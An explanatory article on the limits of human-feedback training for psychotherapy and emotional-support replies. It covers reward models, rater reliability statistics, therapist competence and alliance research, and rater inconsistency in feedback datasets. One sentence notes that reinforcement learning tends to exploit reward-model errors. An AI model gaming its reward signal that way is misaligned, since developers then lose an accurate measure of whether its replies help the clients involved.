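# Why human feedback is hard to use for psychotherapy and other tasks without a clear standard

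## What does training on human feedback assume, and when does a task lack a clear standard?

Human feedback means people's judgements of an AI model's outputs, which developers use to train and test models. These are mostly large language models, programs that produce text one word or part of a word at a time. The people who judge the outputs, called raters, may be paid workers, professionals or ordinary users. The method appeals to developers because many qualities that people want from a chatbot, such as tact, are easy to recognise but hard to express as a formula. It works best when raters can tell good outputs from bad ones and broadly agree on which are good.

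Both conditions are hard to meet in psychotherapy and emotional support, which are no longer marginal uses of language models. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that nearly a quarter of US adults, and more than one in eight adolescents and young adults, use language models for mental health support. Below, a client is anyone who seeks help from a therapist or an AI system, and a reply is one model output in such a conversation.

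### From judgements to a trained model

Developers start with a model that has learned the general patterns of language from an enormous body of text. It writes fluently but has no particular tendency to answer well. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of prompts with answers that people wrote, which the model learns to imitate. *Large language models for mental health* (Triantafyllopoulos, Terhorst and colleagues, 2024) compares the whole sequence to a therapist's education, in which the therapist learns the language, studies techniques from examples, and then refines them under supervision, which corresponds to human feedback.

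Imitation is limited because good written answers are expensive and, for something like tone, there is no single correct text to copy. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give this as the reason for the next stage, in which people compare answers instead of writing them. This stage, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

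1. **Collect judgements.** The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt and a rater puts them in order. That is a ranking, or with two answers a pairwise comparison. Developers can also ask for a score, a number for a single answer, for example from 1 to 5. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes training on rankings as the common practice. Raters may also mark how strongly they prefer one answer. One early project used an eight-point scale for this, and its developers still reduced each judgement to a plain "A" or "B" before training.
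2. **Fit a reward model.** Developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that puts out a single number, and adjust it, by way of a formula that turns comparisons into scores, until the answers that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.
3. **Train the language model to score well.** The language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its fine-tuned starting point. Without it, training tends to exploit errors in the reward model instead of improving the answers.

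Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the middle step: it adjusts the language model straight from the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with a real comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The rater preferred the other model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. Anyone could have confirmed that choice with a newspaper, so the rater's preference here reflects a fact. But as Lambert points out, the chosen answer in any comparison is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

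The procedure also assumes that what people want can be expressed as a number. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) state explicitly in *RLHF Deciphered* that RLHF assumes a hidden reward function governs the feedback people give, and that a machine-learning model can approximate it. The model would approximate the reward function of whoever does the rating. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that mental health patients or clinicians had rated the existing datasets.

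### One message, three replies

An invented client writes that their sister never calls and that they are going to cut her off. The model produces three replies.

- **Reply V** (for "validate") comforts the client and agrees. It is painful always to be the one who reaches out, and nobody has to keep making room for a sister who makes no effort.
- **Reply Q** (for "question") comforts the client and questions the interpretation. The silence hurts, and might there be some reason for it other than indifference?
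- **Reply P** (for "plan") offers practical steps: send the sister a message that proposes a time to talk, and put off the decision for a month.

Chi and colleagues divide supportive replies into soothing (emotional comfort), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the client's account of who did what and who is to blame). V and Q both soothe and can sound equally warm, but V also endorses, while Q reframes. P does little of any of these and focuses on the problem.

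A rater now has to say which reply is best.

### Three assumptions

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for a rater's answer to be worth training on: the rater must have a judgement about the reply, the question must capture that judgement, and, where raters differ, combining their answers must recover the truth.

Raters need to have a judgement to report, and survey researchers have doubted for sixty years that people always do. Philip Converse found in 1964 that when interviewers asked the same people the same political question months apart, the answers on several issues were close to random. Many respondents had no opinion and gave one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Someone who has never thought about estrangement between siblings may do the same with V, Q and P, or may form an opinion on the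 spot from whatever stands out in the text. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters did not notice when the researchers swapped the raters' stated preferences.

Even when a rater has a settled view, the wording of the question can prevent the answer from reflecting it. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that in "Which reply is more helpful?", "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. In the sister case, those readings plausibly favour Q, V and P respectively. Three conscientious raters with identical instructions could therefore pick three different winners, each with good reason under their own reading of the question. Checking each rater's consistency will not reveal this, since a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "supportive" is consistent.

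Combining many raters' judgments cancels out random errors, but it doesn't resolve a lasting disagreement. If half of all raters prefer responses that comfort the client and half prefer responses that challenge the client, adding another thousand raters will only measure the split more precisely. Developers commonly train the reward model to predict the majority's choice, and the single score it outputs doesn't show that the raters disagreed.

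Ghafouri and colleagues expect these assumptions to hold reasonably well where raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have lasting views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many ordinary comparisons, in which one answer is plainly better, probably meet these conditions. The paper places emotional support among the settings where problems are more likely. When the researchers dropped the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the verdicts depended heavily on which raters were included, but not that the new verdicts were right.

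### Four ways a standard can be missing

Researchers often divide tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when there is a definitive truth to measure an answer against, as with a sum or a piece of code that either runs or fails, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, describes a more practical test in which two experts read the task description and each write a checking procedure. The description is clear enough if every answer that passes one check also passes the other.

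Two clinicians would have trouble agreeing on how to judge a reply to the sister message. One might require it to acknowledge the hurt and respect the client's decision, while the other might require it to examine whether the sister's silence means what the client thinks it means. V passes the first check and fails the second. The word "subjective" covers at least four different problems that call for different remedies, so it is a poor diagnosis here.

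Competent people can have different aims. Psychotherapy has many clinical approaches, or settled views of what good care is, and a clinician's approach shapes what they look for in a reply. One clinician may want the client to feel heard first, while another may want the belief about the sister examined while it is fresh. More information or time may not lead them to agree.

In other cases everyone wants the same thing for the client, but the rater cannot see the facts that determine how to get it. Q is kind if the sister has been ill since the spring, but it may be insulting if she has bullied the client for twenty years and cutting her off would be good for the client. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study of how psychiatrists rate AI replies, describes this as a structural gap in information. A clinician in the room draws on body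 language and a long history with the patient, while a rater has only the text.

Raters also have to choose between responses before the outcome has happened, because the outcome is the change in a client's symptoms or life over weeks or months. A response may bring relief tonight but leave the client lonelier months later. Even a rater with the client's entire file would have to predict the outcome.

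Finally, experts may recognise quality without being able to state the rule, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of it there might be. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, law, journalism and fiction, along with 317 million judgements on them, such as votes, prizes and acceptances. They then tried to predict the judgements with computer programs that check definite features of a text, with those programs plus written criteria applied by a language model, and with a model that learned directly from the texts and judgements. Programs and written criteria together accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in creative writing and peer review. The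 remainder is preference that people share but that the best available wording does not capture.

Spangher and colleagues do not claim that this remainder is tacit knowledge; they only rule out a number of other explanations. Their seven fields do not include therapy, so applying the result to it takes a further step, though a fairly short one. Jafari and colleagues remark that warmth and attunement are hard to translate into points on a scale. Parks, Travers and colleagues, whose employer sells a mental health chatbot, write in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (2025) that criteria for such systems are deceptively difficult to write, and that the criteria raters have in mind shift as they see more examples.

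Tasks differ in how many of these troubles they have, and how badly.

| Task | Competent people hold different aims | Deciding facts are out of the rater's sight | The effect comes later | Experts cannot state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Not about correctness; somewhat about elegance | No | No | Only for elegance |
| Summary | Somewhat: what to keep, how short to be | Sometimes: what the reader needs it for | Rarely | Partly |
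| Poem | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Largely |
| Therapy reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but that doesn't settle whether mathematicians will admire it. On individual mathematics tasks, Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria failed to account for 8% to 26% of the preference. Comparing a therapy reply with a poem is more instructive. Taste in poetry varies at least as much as clinical approach does, but a rater who reads a poem is one of the readers it is meant for, so the rater's response is a small sample of the effect the poem is meant to have. A therapy reply is meant for the client, so the rater's response is evidence about how it will later affect someone else.

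These are matters of degree, and therapy does have some standards. A rater doesn't need a theory of psychotherapy to reject a reply that mocks the client. It is harder to choose among replies that are all defensible, and developers most need guidance on those choices as models improve.

### Reliability, validity and the statistics of agreement

Two terms from the science of measurement help distinguish the remaining problems. Reliability is how much repeated or independent judgements of the same reply agree. Validity is how well a judgement measures what it is meant to measure, which here is whether the reply helps the client. A panel that picks V every time is perfectly reliable, but its judgement is not valid if V makes the client lose their relationship with a sister who was only ill.

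Validity is hard to measure because it requires finding out what helped. Reliability is easier to measure, and four statistics are commonly used.

**Percentage agreement** is the share of cases in which raters gave the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it can easily make raters look more reliable than they are. Suppose two raters label replies "safe" or "unsafe" without reading them, each choosing "safe" at random 90% of the time. Both will say "safe" for 81% of the replies and "unsafe" for 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance.

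**Kappa**, which Jacob Cohen developed for pairs of raters, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two raters now read the replies and agree on 91%, when chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. The correction can lower the score sharply when one label is very common, a known limitation that *Understanding interobserver agreement* (2005) mentions. McHugh (2012) describes a laboratory study in which human and automated readings of samples agreed 94.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.555. She advises reporting both percent agreement and kappa.

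**The intraclass correlation**, or ICC, suits numerical scores. Scores vary both because the replies differ and because raters judge them differently, and the ICC estimates the share of the variation that comes from the replies. Jafari and colleagues obtained an ICC of 0.269 from their three psychiatrists, meaning that about 27% of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between replies.

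There are several versions of the ICC, and they can give different results for the same scores. Say one rater gives V, Q and P the scores 5, 3 and 4, and a harsher colleague gives them 4, 2 and 3. Both raters rank the replies in the same order, but their scores are always one point apart. An ICC for consistency ignores this constant gap and comes to 1, while an ICC for absolute agreement counts it and comes to 0.67. Averaging several raters' scores also raises the ICC, which for the psychiatrists went from 0.269 for a single rater to 0.525 for the mean of all three. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, therefore ask researchers to report which version they used. They add that a low ICC can arise simply because the items hardly differ from one another, which is a real possibility when every reply comes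 from the same polished model.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines **Krippendorff's alpha**, a measure of agreement between raters, as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for labels and scores, and for any number of raters. A value below zero means that raters disagree more than they would by chance, for instance because one tends to give high scores where another gives low ones.

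| Statistic | Suits | Usual thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Labels and choices | Many texts want at least 80% |
| Kappa | Labels and choices, two raters | 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect; McHugh calls anything under 0.60 inadequate |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Jafari and colleagues: under 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 and over excellent. Koo and Li: under 0.5 poor, 0.5–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.9 good, over 0.9 excellent |
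| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels or scores, any number of raters | 0.80 by custom; 0.667 the lowest for tentative conclusions |

The thresholds are conventions, and an ICC of 0.65 is "good" on one scale and "moderate" on the other. Koo and Li say that no standard value for acceptable reliability exists. Relying on the ICC value is therefore safer than relying on its label. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) gives 0.75 as the conventional minimum for measures that inform clinical decisions.

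The usual reading of these figures also assumes that when two raters differ, only one can be correct. McHugh therefore treats 80% agreement as a sign that 20% of the data is wrong. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where a sample either has the abnormality or does not. But two clinicians who disagree over V and Q may have read the message with equal care and want different things for the client. Their kappa would be just as low if they disagreed because one of them had skimmed the message.

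## How does psychotherapy judge its own work?

Psychotherapy researchers were scoring therapists long before chatbots existed, because clinical trials have to show that therapists delivered the treatment under test. Training courses also score therapists to decide who passes. Researchers and trainers usually avoid the disagreement between clinical approaches by judging a therapist against a written description of one therapy rather than against good care in general.

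Adherence is the extent to which a therapist uses the methods that the therapy's manual prescribes. Competence is how skillfully the therapist uses them, including whether they suit the client and the moment. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022) note in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* that some adherence has to come before competence. Nobody can judge how well a therapist used a method that the therapist never used. If a manual tells therapists to help clients test their beliefs, a therapist adheres to it by asking the client with the silent sister whether the silence might have another explanation. A therapist who asked this in the first minute, in the tone of a cross-examination, would be adhering to the manual just as closely but with much less competence.

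### Scoring a recorded session

Much of this work concerns cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which therapist and client examine and try to change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. The best-known instrument is the Cognitive Therapy Scale. Raters usually watch or listen to a whole session and score the therapist on about a dozen items. The 11-item version in *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* covers general therapeutic skill, the structure of the session and the choice of CBT methods, and a total of 40 counts as a pass. A revised version has 12 items scored from 0 to 6. According to *A quantitative process evaluation of a feasibility randomised controlled trial*, an average below 1 means "incompetent", above 5 means "expert", and 3 is the minimum acceptable.

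Trained raters can agree well on such scales. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012) used a 16-item scale written for one treatment of one condition. The five raters had all practised the therapy. Each trained for at least two days and scored at least 15 practice tapes, and the group had to reach consensus before rating the study sessions. The raters also met throughout the study to discuss discrepancies and keep their standards from drifting apart. Two raters independently scored each of 68 sessions, and the ICC for the mean of their scores was 0.84. By the standard formula, that corresponds to about 0.72 for a single rater, compared with 0.269 for the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues.

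Other teams have come close with less preparation. Mehl, Hautmann and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, gave five raters ten hours of training and obtained an ICC of 0.77 on 13 recordings. Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues (2022), in *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, cut the revised scale to four items and the recordings to 15-minute samples. Four experienced therapists still scored the sessions much as experts had on the full scale, with ICCs from 0.71 to 0.88. The trainers who used the 11-item version agreed less closely, with an ICC of 0.61 on the 15 sessions they all scored, although they agreed 93% of the time on whether the therapist had passed.

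These raters had advantages that people who rate AI replies often lack: long recordings, practice and regular discussion. Most importantly, the scale already specified what therapy should aim for. A rater using a cognitive therapy scale would probably prefer reply Q, which questions the client's interpretation, to reply V, which endorses it, whatever their own clinical approach. So the raters' agreement is about how well someone did cognitive therapy.

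Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing their raters. In a study of another CBT scale, Lervik, Knapstad and colleagues (2021, *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version*) gave four senior psychology students a three-day course and ten practice sessions. Only one of the four scored well enough to continue. That student and an expert then both scored 29 sessions, reaching ICCs of 0.70 to 0.80 on most parts of the scale. The researchers had selected this pair for agreeing, so figures like these are weak evidence of how far clinicians in general would agree.

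### Do the clients of high-scoring therapists do better?

If competence scores are valid, clients should improve more when their therapists score higher. Researchers usually measure this link with a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when scores and outcomes have no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the scores account for.

*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) is a meta-analysis of 36 studies. Power and colleagues later published one of 62 studies.

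| Meta-analysis | Adherence and outcome (r) | Competence and outcome (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Power and colleagues: studies that did not separate out differences between therapists | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Power and colleagues: studies that did | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Only the 0.17 is statistically distinguishable from zero, and it amounts to about 3% of the variation in outcomes.

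The last two rows differ because some therapists get better results than others whatever technique they use. Researchers mostly attribute this to interpersonal skill. A warm therapist may both get good results and impress the raters, so competence scores could predict outcomes even if the techniques had no effect. Studies can correct for this by modelling which clients saw which therapist. In the seven studies that did so, the correlation fell to 0.03. But those studies had only 517 clients in total, and the plausible range runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so a correlation of 0.17 is still possible.

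Power and colleagues are more optimistic than these figures alone would justify, because of a third measure, integrity. It combines adherence and competence with a check that the therapist did not stray into another therapy. Integrity correlated with outcome at 0.15 in studies that ignored differences between therapists (four samples) and at 0.23 in studies that modelled them (three samples). These results give only weak support for optimism, because the samples are few and the studies defined integrity differently.

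The studies behind these averages also differ widely. Power and colleagues found the strongest link between competence and outcome in treatments for anxiety disorders and in cognitive therapy. The link was negative in treatments for addiction and in emotion-focused therapy. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of seven CBT studies, which found a correlation of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. The link may be stronger in CBT because it contains more techniques that a therapist can do badly. The difference may also be due to the type of problem rather than the type of therapy, since most of the emotion-focused studies were of treatments for trauma.

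There are good reasons to think the true link between competence and outcomes is stronger than the pooled figures. Trials select, train and supervise their therapists, which leaves little variation in competence to correlate with outcomes. Power and colleagues expect larger effects in ordinary clinics for this reason. The relation may also not be linear. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a CBT study by Branson and colleagues that found no steady trend, although the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst. A scale might therefore identify very bad therapy even if it can't reliably rank decent therapy. The pooled figures could also overstate the link, because a cooperative client makes a therapist look skilled and is also more likely to recover.

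The social anxiety study by Ginzburg and colleagues provides the best evidence for competence ratings. Separate assessors, who did not know the competence scores, judged how much each client had improved. Competence strongly predicted their judgements, in a model that accounted for 48% of the variation in overall improvement. The figure was 20% for a second measure, of social fear and avoidance. Neither adherence nor client difficulty improved the prediction. Four of the six items that individually predicted improvement were specific to this treatment, including whether the therapist chose suitable strategies for changing the thoughts that maintain social anxiety.

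A scale written for one treatment of one disorder may well be more valid than a general one. Ginzburg and colleagues suggest this, but they note that only a direct comparison of the two kinds of scale could show it. Their study had only 34 clients and 10 therapists, so 48% could easily be an overestimate. It also did not measure empathy, warmth or the quality of the relationship.

Lervik and colleagues studied a larger sample, 132 clients with anxiety, depression or both in Norwegian primary care, and used a general CBT scale. Competence scores did not predict how the clients fared. On average, the therapists scored below the study's threshold for adequate competence, and their scores drifted down during treatment while the clients' symptoms fell a great deal. Some of the clients would have recovered anyway, so this doesn't prove that competence was irrelevant, but anyone who saw only the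 competence scores would have misjudged how the clients were doing. The raters also barely distinguished adherence from competence. They scored both at once, item by item, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.97.

All of these studies are correlational. An experiment would raise some therapists' competence scores and test whether their clients benefited. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* (2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind, in which feedback on therapists' competence raised their scores. Their clients' depression did not improve more than it would have without the feedback, and neither did the relationship between therapist and client. This is only one trial, but it is the closest human equivalent to training a language model on a score. With enough training, raters can agree closely on a measure that is only weakly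 related to whether the client benefits. High agreement between raters (a high ICC) is therefore no evidence that their ratings are worth optimising. The same applies when researchers use therapy scales to score AI systems, as they have begun to do.

### The relationship as a measure

Another tradition focuses on the therapeutic alliance, the collaboration between therapist and client. In an influential account by the psychologist Edward Bordin, the alliance consists of agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on its tasks, and a personal bond. Researchers usually measure it with short questionnaires that include items such as "My therapist and I respect each other".

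Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 independent samples with about 30,000 clients. The alliance correlated with outcome at 0.278, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcome. This correlation is modest, but it is well above what the meta-analyses found for competence and varies little between kinds of therapy. Competence ratings may predict outcome partly because they also measure the alliance. Webb and colleagues found a weaker link between competence and outcome in studies that controlled for the alliance, although Power and colleagues found no significant difference when they tested this again.

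Who can best judge the alliance matters for human feedback. Clients' ratings of it correlated with outcome at 0.25, as did those of other participants, such as partners and family members. Ratings by therapists and outside observers correlated at 0.22. The difference between clients and observers was only a statistical trend. So clients, who have no training, predict outcomes at least as well as professionals do. But clients often fill in the outcome questionnaire too, and a client in a generous mood may give favourable answers on both.

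A more serious objection is that clients who are already recovering probably think better of their therapists. The correlation is higher for alliance ratings from the end of therapy (0.30) than for early ones (0.22), which fits this explanation, though measurements taken close together tend to correlate more strongly anyway. But Flückiger and colleagues cite studies that followed clients from session to session and found that changes in a client's alliance came before changes in symptoms. This makes it less likely that the alliance is only a by-product of recovery, although something else, such as a change in the client's life, could still affect both.

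Even if the alliance does cause improvement, raters could not easily score it in a single reply. Flückiger and colleagues point out that an observer can identify one statement as empathic but cannot code any one response as "the alliance", which develops over many exchanges. A rater comparing V, Q and P could judge which is most empathic. To judge whether the client and the AI system are working towards the same goal, the rater would need to know what the client wanted and what happened next.

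A good alliance is also not the same as giving clients what they ask for. In a session that Flückiger and colleagues reproduce, the client calls the therapist the expert and asks to be told what to do. The therapist thanks the client for the trust and says the two of them first need a shared understanding of the situation. A rater who saw only that exchange might mark the therapist down for not answering the question.

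The therapeutic relationship is also difficult to measure. It was the only part of the Norwegian scale on which the raters agreed poorly, with an ICC of 0.44. Scales designed to measure the alliance do better, with observers typically reporting coefficients above 0.8. However, Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 different instruments in their studies, and even the well-established ones share less than half of their variance, so two teams can both report a reliable measure of the alliance when they have measured rather different things.

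### Do some therapies work better than others?

Using a competence scale assumes that the therapy it describes is worth doing well. Psychotherapists have argued since the 1930s about whether the choice of therapy matters. The claim that all therapies work equally well is called the Dodo Bird Verdict, after the character in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* who declares that everybody has won the race. The claim is still controversial, as Sanders (2026) writes in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, even though researchers have run many meta-analyses to settle it.

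Supporters of the verdict credit recovery mainly to what therapies have in common, such as a trusted helper and a plan that makes sense to the client. Michael Lambert's *Presidential address* (2007) to a society of psychotherapy researchers put the typical difference between two active treatments at 0 to 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. The weak link between adherence and outcomes also fits this view. If specific techniques caused most of the recovery, therapists who followed them more closely should get better results.

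Opponents reply that an average over all therapies and all problems can hide real differences in particular cases. Ginzburg and colleagues list trials in which cognitive therapy for social anxiety compared favourably with exposure therapy, interpersonal therapy, group CBT and medication. But people who believe in a therapy often run the trials of it, which researchers call allegiance. David Clark, one of Ginzburg's co-authors, helped to develop the treatment their paper tests. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (2025) compares humanistic therapy with other therapies and considers whether allegiance, or poor delivery of one of the treatments, could explain the differences that trials find. It found that one aspect of delivery, how closely therapists followed the treatment, made no difference to the comparison.

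This dispute affects who should rate AI replies. If the main therapies are about equally effective, outcome research can't show that one clinical approach is correct, and a clinician who prefers V and a clinician who prefers Q may both be good at helping people. Training a model on the average of their ratings would then blend two workable approaches into something neither clinician practises. If cognitive therapy is better for social anxiety, that is a reason to give cognitive therapists' ratings more weight for clients with social anxiety, but not for a client who is upset about a sister.

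### Noticing when a client gets worse

Therapists might still be good judges of how their own clients are doing, despite the limits of the scales. An important test is whether they notice harm. Roughly 5% to 10% of clients leave therapy worse than they started.

*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), a study by Hannan and colleagues, tested this with 40 therapists, half of them trainees and half experienced. As Lambert describes it, after every session for three weeks, the therapists recorded whether they thought the client was worse off than at the start of therapy and whether they expected the client to be worse off at the end. They knew the purpose of the study, which questionnaire would define deterioration, and that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate.

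Of 550 clients, the therapists predicted that three would deteriorate. One of the three did, and so did 39 others.

The therapists' predictions were still correct for 509 of the 550 clients, or 93%, because most clients do not get worse. Percentage agreement between raters is misleading in the same way when they label nearly everything "safe". The therapists also correctly recognised 16 clients as worse off at the time of a session, but did not use this to predict how therapy would end.

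The researchers compared the therapists with statistical rules. Clients in this research programme filled in the Outcome Questionnaire-45 before each session, which takes five to ten minutes and covers symptoms, relationships, functioning at work or school, and quality of life. A change of 14 points counts as reliable. The rules compare a client's progress with that of earlier clients who had a similar starting score, and raise an alarm when the client is doing much worse than expected. Over the same three weeks, they flagged 77% of the clients who went on to deteriorate. Counting warnings over the whole of treatment, Hannan and colleagues report that the rules flagged 85% of them by the third session and all of them by the end.

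This came with many false alarms. Lambert estimates that, across several studies, only about one in five flagged clients deteriorates. A false alarm does little harm if it only prompts a therapist to look again, and Lambert reports that the warnings did help. About 20% of flagged clients ended therapy worse off when their therapists received no warning, compared with 8% to 15% when their therapists were warned. Four false alarms in every five warnings would matter much more for an automatic decision, such as whether to reward or penalise an AI system.

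The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the therapists. The warnings and the definition of deterioration both relied on the same questionnaire, so the rules only had to predict later answers from earlier ones. Lambert acknowledges this and would have preferred several outcome measures. But this unfairness can hardly explain why therapists who knew the questionnaire and its cut-offs missed 39 of 40 cases of deterioration.

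Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, examined therapists' notes instead of asking for predictions. They searched five years of records from a university counselling centre for sessions at which a client's score was at least 14 points worse than at the start, then read what the therapist had written afterwards. Of 70 such notes, 15 (21%) mentioned that the client was worse, two recorded an improvement, and 41 contained nothing about progress. Because therapists might have found it too hard to remember how a client had been weeks earlier, the researchers also looked for scores that worsened by at least 30 points from one session to the next. They found 41 such cases, and therapists noted the decline in 13 of them (32%).

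A therapist can notice something and not write it down, so these figures probably understate what the therapists knew. The lead researcher also classified the notes without a second rater to check the coding. Still, a clinical note should record a sudden drop of that size. When Hatfield and colleagues surveyed other therapists about how they know a client has deteriorated, 32 of the 36 who gave usable answers mentioned worsening symptoms. The response rate was low, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the notes.

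The therapists in both studies had met their clients in person, often several times. A clinician who rates an AI reply sees only the text, and is even less likely to know whether the client is getting worse. Questionnaires that clients fill in over time can pick up some of what therapists miss, so they might also serve as a training signal for AI systems.

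## Why do raters disagree when the criteria are vague?

Suppose one rater prefers reply V, which takes the client's side against the silent sister, and another prefers reply Q, which asks whether the silence might have some other explanation. The first rater may never have thought about estranged siblings and picked the warmer text. The second may have a firm view from twenty years of practice, but the dataset records one vote for each.

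### Four causes and how to tell them apart

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out why raters disagree before combining their votes, because the remedy depends on the cause. Some raters have no opinion, and some interpret a word such as "helpful" differently. Others form an opinion on the spot based on what they notice, so Q seems cold if they focus on the client's hurt and wise if they focus on the word "never". Still others want different things for the client.

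| Cause | Test that detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Show the rater the same reply again later; the scores swing widely | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
| Opinion built on the spot | Reword the material without changing its meaning; the scores shift | Improve the question and use the answers with caution |
| Different reading of a criterion | Interview raters, or compare how groups of raters answer several related questions | Rewrite the criterion |
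| Different values | The answers survive repetition and rewording, and fit the rater's other answers | Train on the answers and keep the differences |

Raters who interpret vague criteria differently can easily seem to have different values. A developer might then build a system that adapts to each rater's supposed taste, when a clearer question would have removed the disagreement.

Careless raters can also give contradictory scores. Developers can catch some of these raters by showing them the same replies in a different order, since a careless rater may keep choosing whichever comes first.

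The most basic check, repeating some items, is cheap. In a task of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Testing the effect of wording requires people who can write good paraphrases. Interviews take much longer, so developers are most likely to skip them, even though they are the only one of these checks that would reveal different readings of a criterion.

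### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues tried these tests on two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same chatbot reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

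The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to a lack of any opinion, 14 to opinions built on the spot, four to carelessness or confusion, and one to a real but unsettled view. They sorted the cases by hand and chose "no opinion" largely when they could not imagine anyone having an opinion about such an exchange, which helps explain why all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries ended up in that category and none of the 18 cases involving matters of opinion, values or writing tasks did. The sample also can't show how common each cause is, because it contains only contradictions. In emotional support, opinions built on the spot are probably a greater danger than a lack of opinion, because a message about a sister gives a rater plenty to react to.

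In the same analysis, the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of the similar pairs they had rated. This probably overstates raters' inconsistency, because the researchers looked for pairs with similar prompts, and a rater who gives different scores to two different replies is not necessarily inconsistent. Of the 136 conflicting pairs in their main sample, only 65 also had identical replies.

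The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to an AI system are. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, and in 17% of cases a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The percentage is rough because there were so few pairs and only one researcher judged which requests were equivalent. But a swing from 100 to 0 is hard to explain as a considered response to the wording.

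The researchers used a different measure to find that 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm flipped when they filtered out inconsistent raters. For each rater, they compared how much the scores varied within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of that rater's scores. They then simulated panels of five raters. The majority verdict changed on 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. So a good part of the change may come simply from using a different pool of raters.

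The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that requests on the same theme differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who notices this will give varied scores and look inconsistent, while one who condemns the whole topic will look consistent. In mental health, filtering out inconsistent raters might remove those who read closely and keep those who treat every mention of self-harm as dangerous. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found that traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted inconsistency, so developers cannot easily avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

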